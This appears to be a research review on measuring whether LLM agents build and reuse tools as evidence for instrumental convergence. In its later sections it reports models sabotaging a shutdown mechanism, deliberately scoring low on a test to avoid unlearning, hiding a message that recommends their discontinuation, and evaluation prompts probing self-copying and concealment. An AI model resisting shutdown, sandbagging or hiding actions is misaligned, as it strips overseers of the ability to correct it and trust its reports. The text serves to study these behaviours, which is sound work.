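*Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence from AI with SkillGenBench, a benchmark of 187 tasks. A model reads a collection of code or long documents and writes skill files about it, either after seeing the task or, in the other condition, as a library written before seeing any of the tasks. A separate model, MiniMax-2.5, then attempts each task with the skills, and the task counts as a success if any of three attempts passes.

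The skills rarely helped much. Zhou and colleagues tried five ways of producing skills, each with six models. Without skills, MiniMax-2.5 solved 13.8% of the tasks based on code collections and 23.4% of those based on documents. Averaged over the six models, only one method did better than this, with 14.4% and 25.0%. These gains are small compared with the uncertainty in each score, about 5 percentage points in either direction.

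Zhou and colleagues compared skills written before the task was known with skills written afterwards, using code tasks and skills written by GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus. The skills written beforehand generally did worse, and sometimes did worse than no skills at all. The researchers attribute this to missing details. For example, one task asks for 100 invented customer profiles with no repeated usernames, and the output must be identical every time. A skill for that task has to include the particular commands that prevent repeats and make the random choices the same on each run, and a general guide to the same code could easily leave them out.

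If a tool built in advance is likely to be worse than one built for a known task, an agent has a reason to wait. The experimenter should therefore measure the quality of tools built before and after the task is known before concluding from a log that an agent prepared too little.

An older set of tests, Fronsdal and Lindner's *MISR* (2024), included a similar comparison for gathering information. In the undirected exploration task, an agent explores an unfamiliar computer system, knowing that it will be asked about the system but not what the questions will be. In the directed version, it has the questions from the start and searches for the answers. Notes from undirected exploration could resemble a collection of general tools, since the agent gathers them before it knows what it will need them for.

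*MISR* also tests tool improvement by having an agent use a calculator or a decoding script that contains a bug. The hardest version includes no hint that the script might be faulty, so the agent has to notice that the output is wrong and repair the script. These tests measure a response to an existing need, and would measure preparation only if the agent could inspect the script before it had any calculations to do.

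SkillGenBench and the exploration task both instruct the agent to prepare, so neither measures its propensity to prepare by choice. To measure that, an experimenter could give the agent SkillGenBench's code collection and a small task, and let it decide whether to write any skills. Writing them would use up part of its budget, and only some agents would be told that more tasks were coming. The exploration task could be changed in the same way, by letting agents stop after finding one file and telling some of them that no questions will follow.

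## Checking whether the tools are used again

Saved tools add to what an agent can do only if they make later work possible or easier, so an experimenter also has to track whether the agent uses them again.

### Reuse, transfer and unused tools

Suppose an agent cleans 50 files and saves 40 programs as it works. It later reuses four of them, and it uses at least one of those four on 30 of the 50 files. The reuse rate is the share of saved tools that the agent uses on a task other than the one it built them for, which is 4 out of 40, or 10%. Some researchers instead report the share of tasks in which the agent uses a saved tool, which is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Both figures describe the same set of programs, so a study has to state which one it reports.

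A tool transfers if it helps with a kind of task that the agent had not met when it built the tool. A date converter written for one address list is useful again if it helps with the next list, but it transfers if it also helps with letters from donors. Planned reuse only requires a tool to help with more tasks of the same kind. General capability accumulation depends on transfer, because an agent preparing for unknown work can't choose tasks to suit its tools.

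Running a tool doesn't show that the tool helped. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied two agents that write code to examine images. In one example, an agent wrote a program that only displayed the picture it already had. Of the problems that one agent, DeepEyesV2, solved with tools, 93.2% could also be solved without them, either by the same agent or by a similar model trained without tools. For the other agent, Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. These agents used a ready-made code interpreter and saved nothing, but a log of saved tools could also include uses that didn't help.

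### The removal test

A better way to measure what a collection of tools contributes is to test the agent with and without it. After the agent has built its tools, the experimenter copies it, gives some copies the full folder and others an empty one, and compares their success or token use on the same new tasks.

A third group should get a folder of irrelevant tools of the same length and format, because extra text can change how a model works, whatever its content. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) reports that models passed 67.5% of tasks with data-science skills written by a language model, 66.9% with equally long advice about office supplies, and 68.3% with no skills. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026) argues that every test of a skill should include an irrelevant text of equal length.

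The tasks must also be ones that a tool could help with. In *SkillCenter* (2026), skills that the software picked by keyword from a large library never did better than three irrelevant ones. But when a task depended on conventions that only one skill explained, supplying that skill made a decisive difference. A removal test will show no benefit from tools that contain only information the model already has, however good the tools are.

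The replacement tools should be irrelevant but harmless, because harmful ones would make the agent's own tools look better than they are. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) tried useful and harmful skills on the same 30 tasks. The agent succeeded 23.0% of the time without skills, 40.0% with the useful ones and 20.0% with the harmful ones.

### Twenty thousand lemmas and one reuse

LEGO-Prover, a system for proving theorems, seemed to be a good example of accumulation. One part writes proofs that a computer can check, and another builds a library of lemmas, small proved results for use in larger proofs. Its creators reported that it outperformed earlier systems and credited the growing library.

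Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked the published logs of LEGO-Prover's successful proofs. They didn't count a lemma's first use, so a lemma that appeared in the solutions to two problems counted as reused once. LEGO-Prover had learned over 20,000 lemmas, and 1,233 of them were in the material it was given when it wrote a successful proof. Only one appeared word for word in two solutions. A search for lemma names, which allows for small changes in the text, found six that appeared in two solutions and none that appeared in more.

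They found much the same in TroVE, which writes Python functions to solve mathematics problems. For each problem, TroVE makes 15 attempts and picks the most common answer. Five attempts ignore its library, five try to add a function and five try to use one already there. After 3,201 problems, the library held 15 functions, two of which had helped with later correct solutions. The function that tests for prime numbers had helped twice, and the one that tests for perfect squares had helped once.

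Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also ran removal tests. When they gave each of 12 problems its own library, so that LEGO-Prover couldn't carry anything from one problem to another, it solved only one fewer. When they stopped TroVE from using its library but still gave it all 15 attempts, its accuracy rose on three of the four subjects they tested and fell slightly on the fourth.

The choice of problems may explain part of this. After reading TroVE's problems, the researchers suspected that the problems were too varied for shared functions to help, and that Python's standard libraries already covered what they had in common. The results therefore show that these two systems did not benefit from reuse on these problems, but not that language models are unable to build a reusable library.

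Newer models did not change the result for LEGO-Prover. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) tested it with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3-mini. GPT-4o-mini copied a lemma from the library word for word in 13 of its 189 successful proofs, so it could use lemmas. But no model used the same lemma word for word in proofs of two different problems.

A model might also adapt a lemma without copying it. To detect this, the researchers measured what share of a lemma's text would have to be deleted or replaced for it to appear in a proof. Lemmas that the system had looked up resembled at least one proof more closely than lemmas it hadn't looked up, but they were no more likely to resemble two proofs. This suggests that the system was writing lemmas too specific to help with a second problem.

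### More attempts or better tools

If LEGO-Prover wasn't reusing its lemmas, something else must have improved its results, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point to computing power. Each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about 6 times as much as an attempt by Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler system without a library, and 14 times as much with o3-mini. The table shows the percentage of problems each system solved. Each row uses a different selection of problems, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

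| Model | Simpler system | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

With GPT-4o and o3-mini, LEGO-Prover is ahead when both systems make the same number of attempts, but the lead disappears or reverses when they spend the same amount.

TroVE's advantage had a similar cause. Its creators reported that it solved 20% of the problems, compared with 12% for a version without a library. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) gave both versions 15 attempts. The version without a library solved 24%, while TroVE solved 22%, or 25% after the researchers corrected a mistake in how it chose its final answer. That one-point lead was not statistically significant.

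A removal test should give the agents without tools as many extra tokens as the other agents used to build their tools. Otherwise, an agent could appear to benefit from its tools when it only had more chances to succeed.

### Skills written by agents and by people

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared skills written by agents with those written by people, using 87 tasks from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. To test self-written skills, they gave an agent a task and told it to write skills for the task without solving it. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skills. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed.

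| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Skills written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Skills that agents wrote themselves lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points, while skills written by people raised it by 18.2 to 24.8. Jiang and colleagues cited a much smaller loss of 1.3 points from an earlier version of the benchmark, so the size of the harm depends on the models and the procedure.

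Li and colleagues examined a small number of runs with unusually large differences between conditions. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex or Gemini, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills, so their contents can't have affected those runs. Something in the procedure besides bad advice probably also lowered the scores. A few runs were missing, but counting them all as failures would explain at most about 3 points of the drop.

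With Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes took effort that the task needed. Agents that read the skills could also repeat mistakes in them. One skill specified millimetres for the measurements in a 3D scan, and two agents that followed it submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The researchers later changed the test to accept that reading of the units. The clearest success was misleading because the skill listed the exact faults in that one task, which made it an answer key.

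*FinSkillBench* suggests that agents gain little even when they load their own skills. Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) had agents write skills for investment tasks and then use them. With one model that failed every task left out, agents loaded their skills in 97.7% of runs, yet their average score rose by only 0.5 points on a 100-point scale. Their median token use doubled, from about 20,000 to 40,000. Skills written by people raised the score by 16.2 points, although these came with tested programs that the agents without skills did not have.

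In both studies, as in part of SkillGenBench, agents wrote skills for a task they were about to attempt, so neither study tested whether a collection of skills becomes useful over many different tasks. But both show that an agent can end up worse off if it writes tools instead of starting on the work.

### Writing skills before or after a first run

An agent might write better skills after trying the task. *EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 office, coding and data tasks, most of which contained several similar problems. In one condition, the agent wrote skills before trying the task. In another, it completed the task once, received its grade and a summary of what it had done, and then wrote skills for a second attempt. The table shows average scores with nanobot, one of the two agent frameworks in the study.

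| Model | No skills | Skills written before | Skills written after a first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 91.0 | 92.9 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.7 | 87.4 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.8 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.5 | 59.9 | 54.3 |

Most of the changes are small, and each model attempted each task only once per condition. DeepSeek's collapse after a first run can't be due to bad skills, because it had not produced any. The same is true of two similar collapses with OpenClaw, the other framework. All three look more like failures of the procedure than evidence about the value of tools.

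For 12 of the tasks, Peng and colleagues calculated how many times the skills that GPT-5.4 mini wrote had to be reused to break even. In running time, skills written beforehand broke even after 14 reuses, and skills written after a first run broke even after 9. In tokens and money they never broke even, because an attempt with the skills used no fewer tokens and cost no less than an attempt without them. Scores were also slightly lower with the skills.

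A control on four other tasks produced an odd result:

| Skill file | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2 |
| Written by the agent beforehand | 58.3 |
| Irrelevant | 55.8 |
| Empty | 74.1 |

The empty file raised the score by 19.8 points and the real one by only 4.1. An empty file contains no useful advice, so the gain must have come from something else, such as the different instructions in that condition or luck. There were only four tasks, so going from complete failure to complete success on one of them changes the average by 25 points. A gain of 4 points is therefore weak evidence that a skill helped.

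Peng and colleagues always tested a skill on the task it was written for, so they measured reuse without measuring transfer.

### Libraries that help with later work

Later systems have had more success, mostly by saving longer procedures and using them on tasks that have more in common. In *SKILLFLOW*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) grouped 166 tasks into 20 families of eight or nine, and the tasks in each family follow the same sequence of steps. An agent starts each family with no skills. After every task, it learns what it got wrong and may add, revise or delete skills before the next one.

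| Model | Change in success (points) | Tasks in which it used a skill | Skills per family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +8.4 | 46% | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +0.6 | 67% | 1.5 |
| Qwen-Coder-Next | −0.6 | 12% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | −6.0 | 85% | 1.1 |

The highest possible rate of skill use is 88%, because the agent has no skills yet during the first task in each family. GPT-5.3 Codex came close to that rate and still did worse than it had without skills. Claude Opus 4.6 used its skills in fewer than half of the tasks and gained the most. It solved 71.1% of the tasks with skills, 51.0% when the researchers gave it the full record of its earlier work instead, and 62.7% with neither. Its skills therefore did more than give it access to its earlier work.

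Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*, provide the best-controlled evidence. Their agents write programs to control simulated robot arms, and a library carries code and notes from the best program for each finished task into the next. To check that agents weren't just benefiting from extra attempts, the researchers compared three conditions with equal time: one long session with the library, one long session without it, and the best of three short sessions without it. If S is the success rate in each condition, then

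S_library − S_short = (S_long − S_short) + (S_library − S_long)

The gain over short sessions combines the benefit of working for longer without restarting and the benefit of the library. If the success rates were 55% with the library, 45% in a long session without it and 40% in the best of three short ones, the library would account for 10 of the 15 percentage points gained.

The library helped most when an agent was already moderately good at the tasks. It added an average of 12.0 points where the agent succeeded 30% to 80% of the time without it, but only 3.0 points below that range and 0.9 above it. Weak agents produced little worth saving and rarely used the library. Strong agents had little room to improve their success rate, but the library could still save them time. On one set of tasks with hidden hardware faults, Claude Opus 5 had reached 96% after 30 minutes with the library, compared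 with 75% without it.

Code for gripping and moving objects also remained useful on new tasks and even in a different simulator, while solutions to particular tasks did not. One routine, written to pick up a bowl by its rim because the bowl was too wide for the gripper, appeared in 66 later programs.

On the hardest set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 46.9% of the time without a library, 42.4% with its own, and 60.6% with one that Opus had built. It could benefit from saved tools, but the ones it had saved itself were poor. Wang and colleagues found that its library consisted mostly of recipes for locating particular objects, with few checks on whether the gripper was holding them.

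Mistakes in saved tools can also persist. One Opus agent wrote a program, based on only sixteen attempts, to check whether it had placed an object correctly. The program later reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong. Because the agent stopped trying whenever the program reported success, it finished with a score of 4.6%, while two other agents with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

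Other robot studies vary how much of a skill library the agent can use. In *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026), success on 20 long tasks rose from 52.9% with no skills to 82.2% with 136 skills from other tasks. *ASPIRE* (2026) also reports steady improvement as its library grew. *META-Robot* (2026) removed skills at random and found a less regular pattern. On one set of tasks, success was 0% with a quarter of the skills, 31.8% with half, 40.2% with three quarters and 37.0% with all of them. It tried only one random selection of each size, so the drop from 40.2% to 37.0% may be due to chance.

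Some libraries make almost no difference. Disabling the library in *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) lowered the agent's score only from 31.4 to 30.3. In *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (2026), agents ran a skill from one library in 5% of attempts and from another in 20.5%, and almost never did so after the researchers adapted the libraries for other sets of tasks. But the libraries also included notes that the agents always saw, so they could have helped even when the agents ran no skills.

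### When declining to build is sensible

These studies measured ability rather than propensity, because agents saved tools on instruction or automatically. But the results affect how an experimenter should interpret an agent's choice to build tools or not. If an agent's own tools lower its success, as in *SkillsBench*, or never save as much as it took to build them, as in part of *EvoClawBench*, then declining to write any is sensible, and is only weak evidence against instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents will seek useful means. If the agent writes them anyway, it is probably acting out of habit or overestimating how much they will help.

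An agent's choice not to build tools is more informative when tools do help, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6 in *SKILLFLOW*. An experimenter should therefore run the removal test first, on separate copies of the agent, and only then let fresh copies choose whether to build tools. If the test measures success, the best tasks are those the agent sometimes completes without tools. If it measures token use, tasks the agent always completes without tools also work, as long as the tools save more tokens than the agent uses to build them.

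Even then, a tool can turn out to be useful by luck, like the name matcher the agent built before anyone mentioned a bird catalogue. The removal test helps the experimenter estimate how much the agent could reasonably have expected the tool to save.

Telling some agents what the removal test found can help show whether they build tools out of habit or because they overestimated how many tokens the tools would save. Suppose tools that take 40,000 tokens to build save only 10,000 over the next twenty tasks. An agent that had overestimated the savings should stop building once it knows this, while an agent that builds out of habit should continue. The experimenter should tell a second group about a different set of tasks, on which the tools save 90,000 tokens. If both groups build less after hearing their figures, the agents may be treating any mention of token use as a hint not to build.

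The experimenter can also let the agent choose between writing its own tools and taking a finished library. GPT-5.6 Sol did better with Opus's library than with its own, so an agent that wants to be more capable should take Opus's if both options take the same effort and it knows how well each library works. An agent that still writes its own is showing a preference for building tools rather than for capability.

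## Which results would count for or against instrumental convergence

Each change described so far leaves at least two of the four explanations possible. Announcing more address lists can't distinguish planned reuse from general accumulation, and changing the goal can't distinguish either of these from task-bound tool-making when the same tool helps with every current task. Combining the changes in one experiment rules out more explanations, because each predicts a different pattern of results across all the changes.

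### One combined experiment

The experimenter can use the nature reserve's archive again. Each agent gets one of 20 goals drawn at random from a published list, and starts with a small task that it can easily do by hand. The tool to watch is the reader, which turns every file format into plain text. Suppose it costs 40,000 tokens to build and saves 8,000 per use, so it never pays for itself on the first task alone. The experimenter then varies three things:

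- The agent hears that nothing follows, that twenty tasks like the first follow, or that twenty unspecified tasks towards its goal follow.
- Its saved files survive into the later tasks, or the experimenter wipes them.
- The archive has mixed formats, or all its files are already plain text, which makes the reader useless.

This gives 12 versions for each goal. Building the reader takes twice as many tokens once the second task has begun, so an agent that expects to need it has a reason to build it before then. If half of the unspecified tasks turn out to need the reader, it saves 48,000 tokens overall.

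| What varies | Task-bound | Planned reuse | General accumulation | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon: twenty similar tasks follow | Doesn't build | Builds | Builds | Usual rate |
| Horizon: twenty unspecified tasks follow | Doesn't build | Doesn't build | Builds | Usual rate |
| Persistence: files wiped | Doesn't build | Doesn't build | Doesn't build | Usual rate |
| Usefulness: files already plain text | Doesn't build | Doesn't build | Doesn't build | Usual rate |
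| Goal: changes between agents | Tools for the current task | Tools for the announced tasks | Same general tools wherever they help | Same tools whether or not they help |
| Timing | When the task needs it | Before a known need | Before any particular need | At its usual point in a job |

The persistence and usefulness rows separate habit from everything else, and only the second row clearly separates planned reuse from general accumulation.

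### A worked update

Bayes' rule shows how much each version matters. It multiplies the prior belief in each explanation by the probability of the result under that explanation, then rescales the products to add up to 100%. The numbers in this example are invented. Before any runs, a researcher gives task-bound tool-making, planned reuse and habit 30% each, and general accumulation 10%. The middle columns of the table show how likely an agent is to build the reader in one run under each explanation. The last column shows the belief in accumulation after one run that goes as accumulation predicts.

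| Version | Task-bound | Planned reuse | Accumulation | Habit | Belief in accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing follows | 5% | 5% | 5% | 60% | 12% |
| Twenty similar tasks | 5% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 16% |
| Twenty unspecified tasks | 5% | 15% | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| Unspecified tasks, files wiped | 5% | 5% | 5% | 60% | 12% |
| Unspecified tasks, reader useless | 5% | 5% | 5% | 60% | 12% |

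The third row raises the belief in accumulation most, from 10% to 25%. Building had an 80% probability under accumulation, and multiplying that by the starting 10% gives 0.08, a quarter of the 0.32 total for all four explanations. But the same run raises the belief in habit from 30% to 56%, so it is far from enough evidence for accumulation by itself.

If each version is run once and every result matches what accumulation predicts, the probability of accumulation rises from 10% to 59% and that of habit falls to 7%. Without the run with unspecified tasks and surviving files, accumulation reaches only 23%, and planned reuse is the most likely explanation at 69%. The probability of accumulation falls most if the agent builds the reader when it is useless, when no task follows or when the files won't survive. One such run lowers accumulation to about 2% and raises habit to 84%.

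Repeating the multiplication over hundreds of runs would produce misleading near-certainty. More runs would give a more exact estimate of a model's building rate, but the probabilities in the table would still be guesses about what each explanation implies.

### The pattern that would support the thesis

Suppose agents build the file reader in 70% of runs when twenty unspecified tasks follow and their files survive, but in only about 10% when nothing follows, when the experimenter wipes the folder, or when the files are already plain text. Suppose also that the agents start building it before the second task arrives, and that the pattern recurs under most of the goals the file reader serves, including ones as different as forecasting sales and cataloguing birds.

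Such a result would be good evidence for instrumental convergence on a small scale. The drop to 10% makes habit an unlikely explanation, the unspecified tasks make planned reuse unlikely, and the early start makes it unlikely that the agents were only reacting to an immediate problem. The range of goals matters most, because general accumulation under a single goal could be specific to that goal.

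### Results that would undercut it

If agents could build a reader, and a removal test had shown that it saves tokens, but they built no more readers with twenty tasks ahead than with none, that would count against the thesis. It would count more heavily if they still built no more after being told exactly how many tokens a reader saves.

The result is harder to interpret if agents with different goals build different tools. If one shared reader would have helped all the agents but each group built something narrower, the agents failed to converge on a means available to them. If each goal needed its own tool, the agents chose well, and the result counts against the idea that tools like the shared reader are useful for most goals.

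If an agent builds useless tools as often as useful ones, that suggests it builds out of habit, and its high building rate no longer supports instrumental convergence. But a strong habit can also hide a weaker response to usefulness, because an agent that already builds in 95% of runs has little room to build more when a tool becomes useful. The experimenter could make the tool harder to build until the usual rate falls to around half, and then compare the useful and useless versions again.

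### What is useful and what agents do

Thorstad separates two claims in Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence. Goal Realization is the claim that certain means would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but that isn't a good enough reason to rob a bank.

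The theorems and arguments of Turner, Gallow and Tarsney mostly concern a claim between these two, about what an ideal agent with a random goal would choose. Claims about trained models are different because these models may choose badly and their goals are not random.

One result can affect these claims differently. Suppose a removal test shows that the reader helps with 16 of the 20 goals, but agents never build it. The claim about usefulness is well supported, the claim about trained models fails for this model and this tool, and the claim about ideal agents is unaffected because it rests on a calculation. If the reader instead helps with only two goals and agents still never build it, the claim about usefulness fails for readers, and agents with the other 18 goals are behaving as an ideal agent would.

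Turner (2026), in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, similarly separates what an environment allows from what an agent chooses. In his example, a person stands in a hallway with a room of apples at one end and a room of bananas at the other, each behind a one-way door. The building makes it impossible to eat both, but which room the person enters depends on the person. Turner uses "psychology" for anything that affects how an AI system computes its next action, and argues that facts about the available plans can't predict a system's behaviour without some assumption about its psychology. A commenter replied that a fact about most possible systems could still be a good first guess about a particular one. In tool experiments, the removal test can measure how useful the reader tool is, and the building rate can measure how often agents choose to build it.

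### Unclear instructions

Agents can appear to pursue a goal of their own when they are only unsure what the user wants. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2025 that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while working through maths problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, rebuilt the experiment to find out why. The agent requested problems one at a time and had to submit all its answers at the end. Partway through, it learned that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted an agent as compliant only if it made that request immediately.

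| Version given to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that this takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| Also told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the agent has submitted its answers | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in every run of the last three versions. If the agents had a strong drive to survive, they should have resisted when they expected to be replaced, so the conflict between the two instructions better explains the resistance. The result depends on the exact wording, though. Palisade's own clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not end it. In Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, models obeyed less often when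 the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request.

A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post argued that the agents had reasoned exactly as instrumental convergence predicts, since a shutdown would have stopped them from finishing the task, and had merely given explicit instructions more weight. One of the authors replied that this was "narrow" convergence, which serves only the task at hand, and that the experiment gave no evidence of a general tendency. The commenter thought convergence could occur without a general tendency or lasting drive, if every new copy of a model worked out that the same means would help, whatever its goal.

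On that view, even making tools only for the current task supports the thesis if agents with many different goals make the same tools. This is a fair reading of Bostrom's wording, but it makes the thesis easy to confirm. The experiments with unspecified tasks test the stronger reading, that agents also gather means for needs they can't yet identify.

In the combined experiment, the agent could interpret "leave the folder in good order for next time" as a request to build a reader. Experimenters can address this by explaining how the agent is scored, telling it that building tools is optional, and checking that the pattern holds across several clear wordings.

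### Rules for designing the tasks

Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, give five rules based on more than 20 environments they had built. Each applies easily to tools:

- Several explanations should be plausible at the start. If an agent's reasoning immediately reveals why it built the reader, there is little to investigate.
- Familiar habits of the model shouldn't predict the behaviour. Adding tests to a program is a poor choice because programmers do it routinely.
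- The user's request should have a single clear meaning.
- Nothing in the environment should nudge the agent. A note from an earlier agent explaining why it pays to save tools would supply both the action and the reason for it.
- The job should resemble real work.

One of their cases shows how much a single rule can affect the result. They told DeepSeek R1 that they wanted to determine whether it could be deployed. It then read a file saying that models scoring above 50% on arithmetic would not be deployed and would have to unlearn what they knew. R1 could score close to 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. Its reasoning showed that what looked like self-preservation was often an attempt to comply, because R1 took the two statements together as a request for a low score. Two rewritten versions of the test cut the rate to 6.5% and 4.2%, and o3's rate fell from 31.6% to zero.

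But the rewrites also changed how the passage about consequences was presented. One labelled it as something for models to ignore, and the other moved it to a list of past changes, so the model may have paid less attention to the consequences. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a companion piece, calls careful changes to the prompt or environment the most effective way to check an explanation, but warns that it can be hard to tell what a change altered. To reduce this problem, an experimenter can make the reader useless in two separate ways, by converting the files to plain text or by supplying a free reader, and see whether both have the same effect.

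### Prompts that urge initiative

An agent may also build more because its prompt praises initiative. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe a study from March 2026 in which Hopman and colleagues found little scheming in realistic settings but a high sensitivity to phrases that promoted agency. (Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the user doesn't share.)

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, measured such effects on a much larger scale at the UK AI Security Institute. They placed 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces where a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing it. They varied 12 features of the situation independently and fitted the results from over 600,000 runs to the equation

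odds of the behaviour = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b sets the starting rate for a particular model and workplace, and each c is the effect of one feature. The odds are the chance that the behaviour happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The equation treats a rise from 5% to 10% as about as large as a rise from 33% to 50%, because each roughly doubles the odds.

Instructions about acting independently had one of the largest effects. The strongest version was "Be agentic and solve problems on your own." Whether the action would achieve anything had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues regard this as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive the models' behaviour, but note that models may have missed the cues about consequences because they were subtler than the others.

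An experimenter can leave out phrases about initiative, or put them in a random half of the runs and estimate their effect separately. To test the thesis, the experimenter also has to add terms for combinations of features to the equation. Without them, each feature multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other features are, but the thesis predicts that unspecified tasks matter only when files survive and the reader is useful.

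### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may build more tools than usual if it suspects a test of its programming ability, or fewer if it suspects a test of its ambitions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda checked the reasoning of agents that did not comply with a shutdown. When nobody had mentioned a shutdown in advance, 33% of these agents wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. When the instructions had told the agents to allow a shutdown, 89% of the few that still resisted wondered the same thing. One of the two researchers compared the situation to an escape room, where an announcement that the game will end early sounds like another puzzle.

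Agents seem less likely to suspect a test when the work is more ordinary. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of their 1,680 runs, though an agent can suspect a test without mentioning it. Suspicion is a more serious problem if it differs between versions of the experiment. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, in three Claude 4.5 models, the cue about whether an action would work changed how often the models voiced suspicion by about as much as threats and conflicts did. Telling an agent that its folder will be wiped could have a similar effect.

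The experimenter should count how often agents in each version of the experiment say they suspect they are being tested, and check that the pattern also holds in runs where they don't say this. The experimenter can also tell some agents that they are in a test of tool use. If this barely changes how much they build in any version, unspoken suspicion probably doesn't explain the results.

### Ability and the observer's eye

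An agent may build nothing because it lacks the skill. The combined experiment can check for this by adding a group of agents that are told to build the reader. If they often fail, the experimenter should offer a finished reader instead.

Observers can also mislead themselves. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on scheming for lacking proper control conditions and a clear theory, and compares it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted him to make the right signs. Terrace also asked whether the chimpanzees were simply making signs more or less at random until they got what they wanted. For tools, the comparable simple explanation is habit, and experimenters should state what it predicts before the first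 run. The people who classify the tools also shouldn't know which version of the experiment each one came from, or they may see foresight in any tool built by an agent with twenty tasks ahead of it.

### What training can change

Training can make a model build tools for reasons unrelated to its current goal. Thorstad describes an agent trained to open chests with keys, which learned to collect keys for their own sake. Where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that a modern language model would make such a crude mistake, and found that GPT-4o could explain why the strategy was bad. But a model that can explain a mistake might still make it, and the agent that picked up a key in a maze with no door was also a language model.

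Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, show that the stage of training can matter a lot. They tested 16 copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, which its developers had saved throughout training and released. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated example answers. In the second, it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. In the last, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it earned rewards for answers that a program could confirm were correct, as in mathematics and coding.

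InstrumentalEval used 76 prompts to test for behaviours such as evading shutdown, self-copying, hiding unwanted actions and pretending to share users' aims. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and responses that scored at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

| Stage of training | Instrumental responses | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
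| After learning from pairs | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The rate nearly doubled by step 200 of training but ended at half its starting value, so testing the model at only one of these points would have missed the reversal. A larger OLMo-3 model's rate also fell, from 35.5% at the start to 22.4% at the end, but the researchers did not test its intermediate stages.

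The decline after step 200 is evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always produces more instrumental behaviour. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for a correct answer to one problem gives a model little reason to gather resources. The peak at step 200 is less certain than the final figure, because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the responses from that step, compared with 88% of the final model's.

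InstrumentalEval measures what a model writes about a described situation, so a low score is weak evidence about whether the model would build tools when given real files and a limited budget. Some of its prompts invite the behaviour they test for. One asks how the model would handle opponents at a climate conference, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice."

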